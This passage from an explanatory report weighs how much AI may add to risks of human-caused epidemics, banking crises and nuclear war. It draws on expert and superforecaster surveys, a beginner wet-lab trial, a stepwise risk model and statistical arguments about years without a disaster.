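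Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Specialists in a danger tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A survey that asked a more precise question got a lower estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median specialist said 0.3%, according to the institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

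The participants then considered 13 abilities that AI might have by early 2026. The median specialist raised the estimate to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it already matched the best team. AI had probably also gained a second of the 13 abilities, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

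The institute asked about a third, more worrying scenario, in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. No published laboratory trial has shown anything like this.

We therefore can't conclude that the risk has already reached 1.5%. The specialists may have assumed that a model with such a high test score would also be a great help in the laboratory. AI has now reached that score, but so far there is no clear evidence that it helps that much.

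The specialists' forecasts suggest that two measures together could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The first is for AI companies to keep their leading models off public download and make the models' safeguards hard to bypass. The second is for major economies to require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If AI let half of non-experts make the virus, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25% without these measures and 0.4% with them. Neither measure is fully in place, since anyone can download capable open-weight models and the new American screening policy does not cover private buyers.

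### How well did the forecasters do?

The Boston trial offered a rare chance to check such judgements. Without knowing the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many beginners would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

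| | With the internet only | With AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups expected AI to help, and all overestimated the beginners. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

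Forecasters had made the opposite mistake about test scores, which rose years earlier than they expected. They underestimated AI's future knowledge and overestimated what beginners could do with its help. Correcting for both errors is not simple, because the first suggests that their risk estimates are too low and the second that they are too high.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the results. They estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that either kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

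A small change seems reasonable because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the trial tested only beginners using models from mid-2025. The trial provides little evidence about experts or states, who can do more harm.

If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. But their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions may prove too low if AI agents can take over the steps where beginners went wrong.

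In the first round, the forecasts varied widely around the median. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, though people can converge on a wrong answer.

In an older forecasting tournament, held from June to October 2022, biological risk experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports both groups' estimates of the chance that an engineered disease would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.8% among the superforecasters. For human extinction, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. Only seven of the experts completed the final survey.

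Forecasters disagreed partly over whether to count only successful past biological attacks, or also failed and suspected ones. The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. They gave about a 10% chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity, but their median forecast for biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The two estimates cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap. Williams suggests that some experts had not linked their overall estimates to specific ways such a disaster could happen, or were thinking of ways the questions did not cover.

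### How one model arrives at 12,000 deaths

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, divides the risk into steps that others can check, rather than asking for a single number. Righetti's model covers attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or larger organisation. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people.

Righetti first estimates how many people have the money and education to try, counting 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. In this estimate, 20% of the first group, 1% of the second and 0.1% of the third could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Of those, about 67% of the biologists and 26% of the people in the other two groups could also overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

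This leaves about 20,000 capable biologists and roughly 100,000 other people. Righetti assumes that each year 0.3 in every million capable biologists would try to start an epidemic, compared with 0.03 in a million of the science graduates and 0.01 in a million of the rest. At these rates, there would be one attempt by a capable attacker about every 120 years. If a fifth of such attempts start an epidemic, the risk is about 0.16% a year.

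Righetti then imagines AI that adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. The rise in risk also depends on several other changes, which the table adds one at a time, using Righetti's central values.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| 11% of science graduates can make a virus, up from 1% | 0.47% |
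| 40% of biologists can, up from 20% | 0.59% |
| 1% of everyone else can, up from 0.1% | 0.69% |
| Capable people other than biologists become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Righetti's own simulations, which allow for uncertainty at each step, give 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it.

A trial could measure the first change, but it accounts for only about a third of the increase. Almost half comes from the last change. Righetti explains in a footnote that more people may try if they know that AI improves their chances. This is plausible but very hard to test. On its own, this change would add only about 0.04 percentage points, but it adds far more at the end of the table because by then AI has made many more people capable.

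The original figures for intent are also weak. Righetti looked at past attempts to obtain biological weapons and judged that, over 30 years, about two people with science degrees might have chosen an epidemic disease if they could have made one. Comparisons with other rare crimes gave different answers. For biologists, the 90% range is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. If every group were a tenth as willing to try as Righetti assumes, the risk with AI would fall from about 1% to 0.1%, however much AI improved their skills.

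The last step is to estimate the number of deaths. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people if it took hold, a figure based mainly on natural epidemics. The model then gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, a difference of 12,000. These are long-run averages, and in about 99 years out of 100 no such epidemic would happen.

The estimate of 12,000 extra deaths may be too low, given its assumptions. Multiplying their central values gives about 24,000. The lower figure is apparently the median of the simulations, and a small chance of a huge epidemic can pull the average far above the median.

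Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Some gave ranges that did not overlap.

The model omits accidents, state programmes and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so the total biological risk should be higher. It also omits new safeguards, which would reduce the risk that AI adds. Above all, the 1.05% is an estimate of the risk from a future AI system that passes the stated tests, not from today's models.

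### Financial crises and nuclear war

Banking crises have happened often enough to estimate their likelihood from history. Since 1870, the average rich country has had one about every 25 years, which is a 4% chance each year. The risk is higher when share prices and private debt rise sharply together. Lagarde's figure for that situation is one in seven within two years.

These base rates do not show how much AI adds to the risk. The surveys of biological risk did not cover banks, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts how likely a banking crisis is. Their experts rated finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, along with information and national security, but a vulnerability rating does not show how likely a crisis is.

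Even a substantial effect could be hard to detect. If AI raised a country's yearly risk from 4% to 5%, the country would suffer one extra crisis per century. Over a decade, 20 such countries would have about ten crises instead of eight. Chance could easily produce that difference, especially because crises tend to strike several countries at once.

The best evidence on nuclear war is again a survey, a large one from 2024. The median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year respectively. These estimates include deliberate wars as well as those that begin with an error or interference with a satellite, and they don't isolate AI's contribution.

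Even a small contribution from AI could matter. If AI increased the experts' yearly figure by a tenth, the risk would rise by only 0.024 percentage points. For a disaster that killed ten million people, that is about 2,400 expected deaths a year, slightly more than Righetti estimates for all lone biological attackers without AI's help. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts thought biology was less likely to cause a global catastrophe than either nuclear war or AI.

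War games cannot supply the missing estimates. Each of Payne's games, for example, began with a crisis Payne designed, and nobody knows how often real leaders will face a similar one or follow a model's advice.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce better estimates. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters, and insurance specialists would separately estimate how likely and how costly each one was. The US government already has insurers do something similar for terrorism, by asking what they would lose if a radioactive bomb exploded in Atlanta. The estimates would still be judgements, but critics could dispute particular steps in a detailed scenario. Keeping the two teams independent would make a vivid story less likely to inflate the estimate of its probability.

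### What do four quiet years show?

In the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nobody is known to have used AI to cause an epidemic, a banking crisis or a nuclear war. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

Suppose that disasters happen independently at a steady average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). The highest rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is therefore:

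*r* = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

After n years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n. After four such years it is 0.75, or three disasters every four years. Reducing the bound to 1% a year would take 300 years without a disaster, and reducing it to 0.3% would take 1,000. The period since 1945 without a nuclear war gives a bound of about 3.7% a year, well above what the experts in the 2024 survey estimated.

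The same four years are weak evidence on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%. A forecaster who believed it was 1% would have put the chance of no disaster in that time at 96%, and one who believed it was 0.1% would have put it at 99.6%. Since both expected no disaster, neither has much reason to change their mind.

Assuming a steady rate is also generous, because AI systems have become more capable. A chatbot from 2022 could not break into a network by itself, so the lack of a disaster that year is little evidence about the risk from the agents of 2026. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". They point out that some AI disasters may be of kinds that nobody has yet observed or even imagined.

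Failed attempts can be more informative, because there should be more of them. Suppose the risk of a successful attack is 1% a year and one serious attempt in 100 succeeds. There should then be about one serious attempt a year, and the chance of none in four years would be only 2%. If investigators could be sure that nobody had tried in that time, they would have good reason to think the risk was below 1% a year.

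Researchers usually cannot be sure how many attacks people have planned or attempted. Public records show about eight American incidents this century involving ricin, a poison from castor beans. But some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate of incidents in public records. Police may keep a foiled plot secret, and an attacker who gives up may leave no trace. False alarms in nuclear warning systems are also hard to count, because governments have disclosed only some of them.

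### Would one disaster make another more likely?

The three risks are correlated. Better AI models or a race between the United States and China could increase all of them, and a military crisis would make attacks on both banks and satellites more likely.

Suppose each of the three disasters has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 3%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.03%. Now suppose one year in ten is unusually dangerous. In those years each disaster has a 5.5% chance, and in other years 0.5%, so the average is still 1%. The chance of at least one disaster hardly changes, but the chance of two or more roughly triples.

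The survey's 24 estimates should not be combined as if the risks were independent. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against this inference because the risks are probably correlated, and they did not ask the experts for a combined estimate.

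Disasters could also make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines a future in which people remain in charge but AI contributes to many harms at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and easier access to weapons. Bales suggests that these harms could interact and do much more damage together than they would separately.

One of these disasters could make another more likely or more harmful. If card payments failed during an epidemic, people told to stay at home might have to go out for cash and food. If banks and a warning satellite failed in the same hour, officers might reasonably take the two failures as signs of an attack, even if each had an innocent cause. After a financial crisis, a government with less money might cut disease surveillance.

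Bales aims to show only that such a chain is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. Bales does not establish how strong the interactions are. The argument also concerns catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term prospects, a much higher threshold than most of the forecasts use.

One disaster could instead make the next less likely. After an AI-aided epidemic, governments might require every DNA supplier to screen orders, and after a long outage, banks might practise rebuilding their records. But a disaster could also push governments towards secrecy and a faster AI race, as in Barak's speculative account of the 2030s. The effect on later risk would depend on which response came first and how long it lasted.
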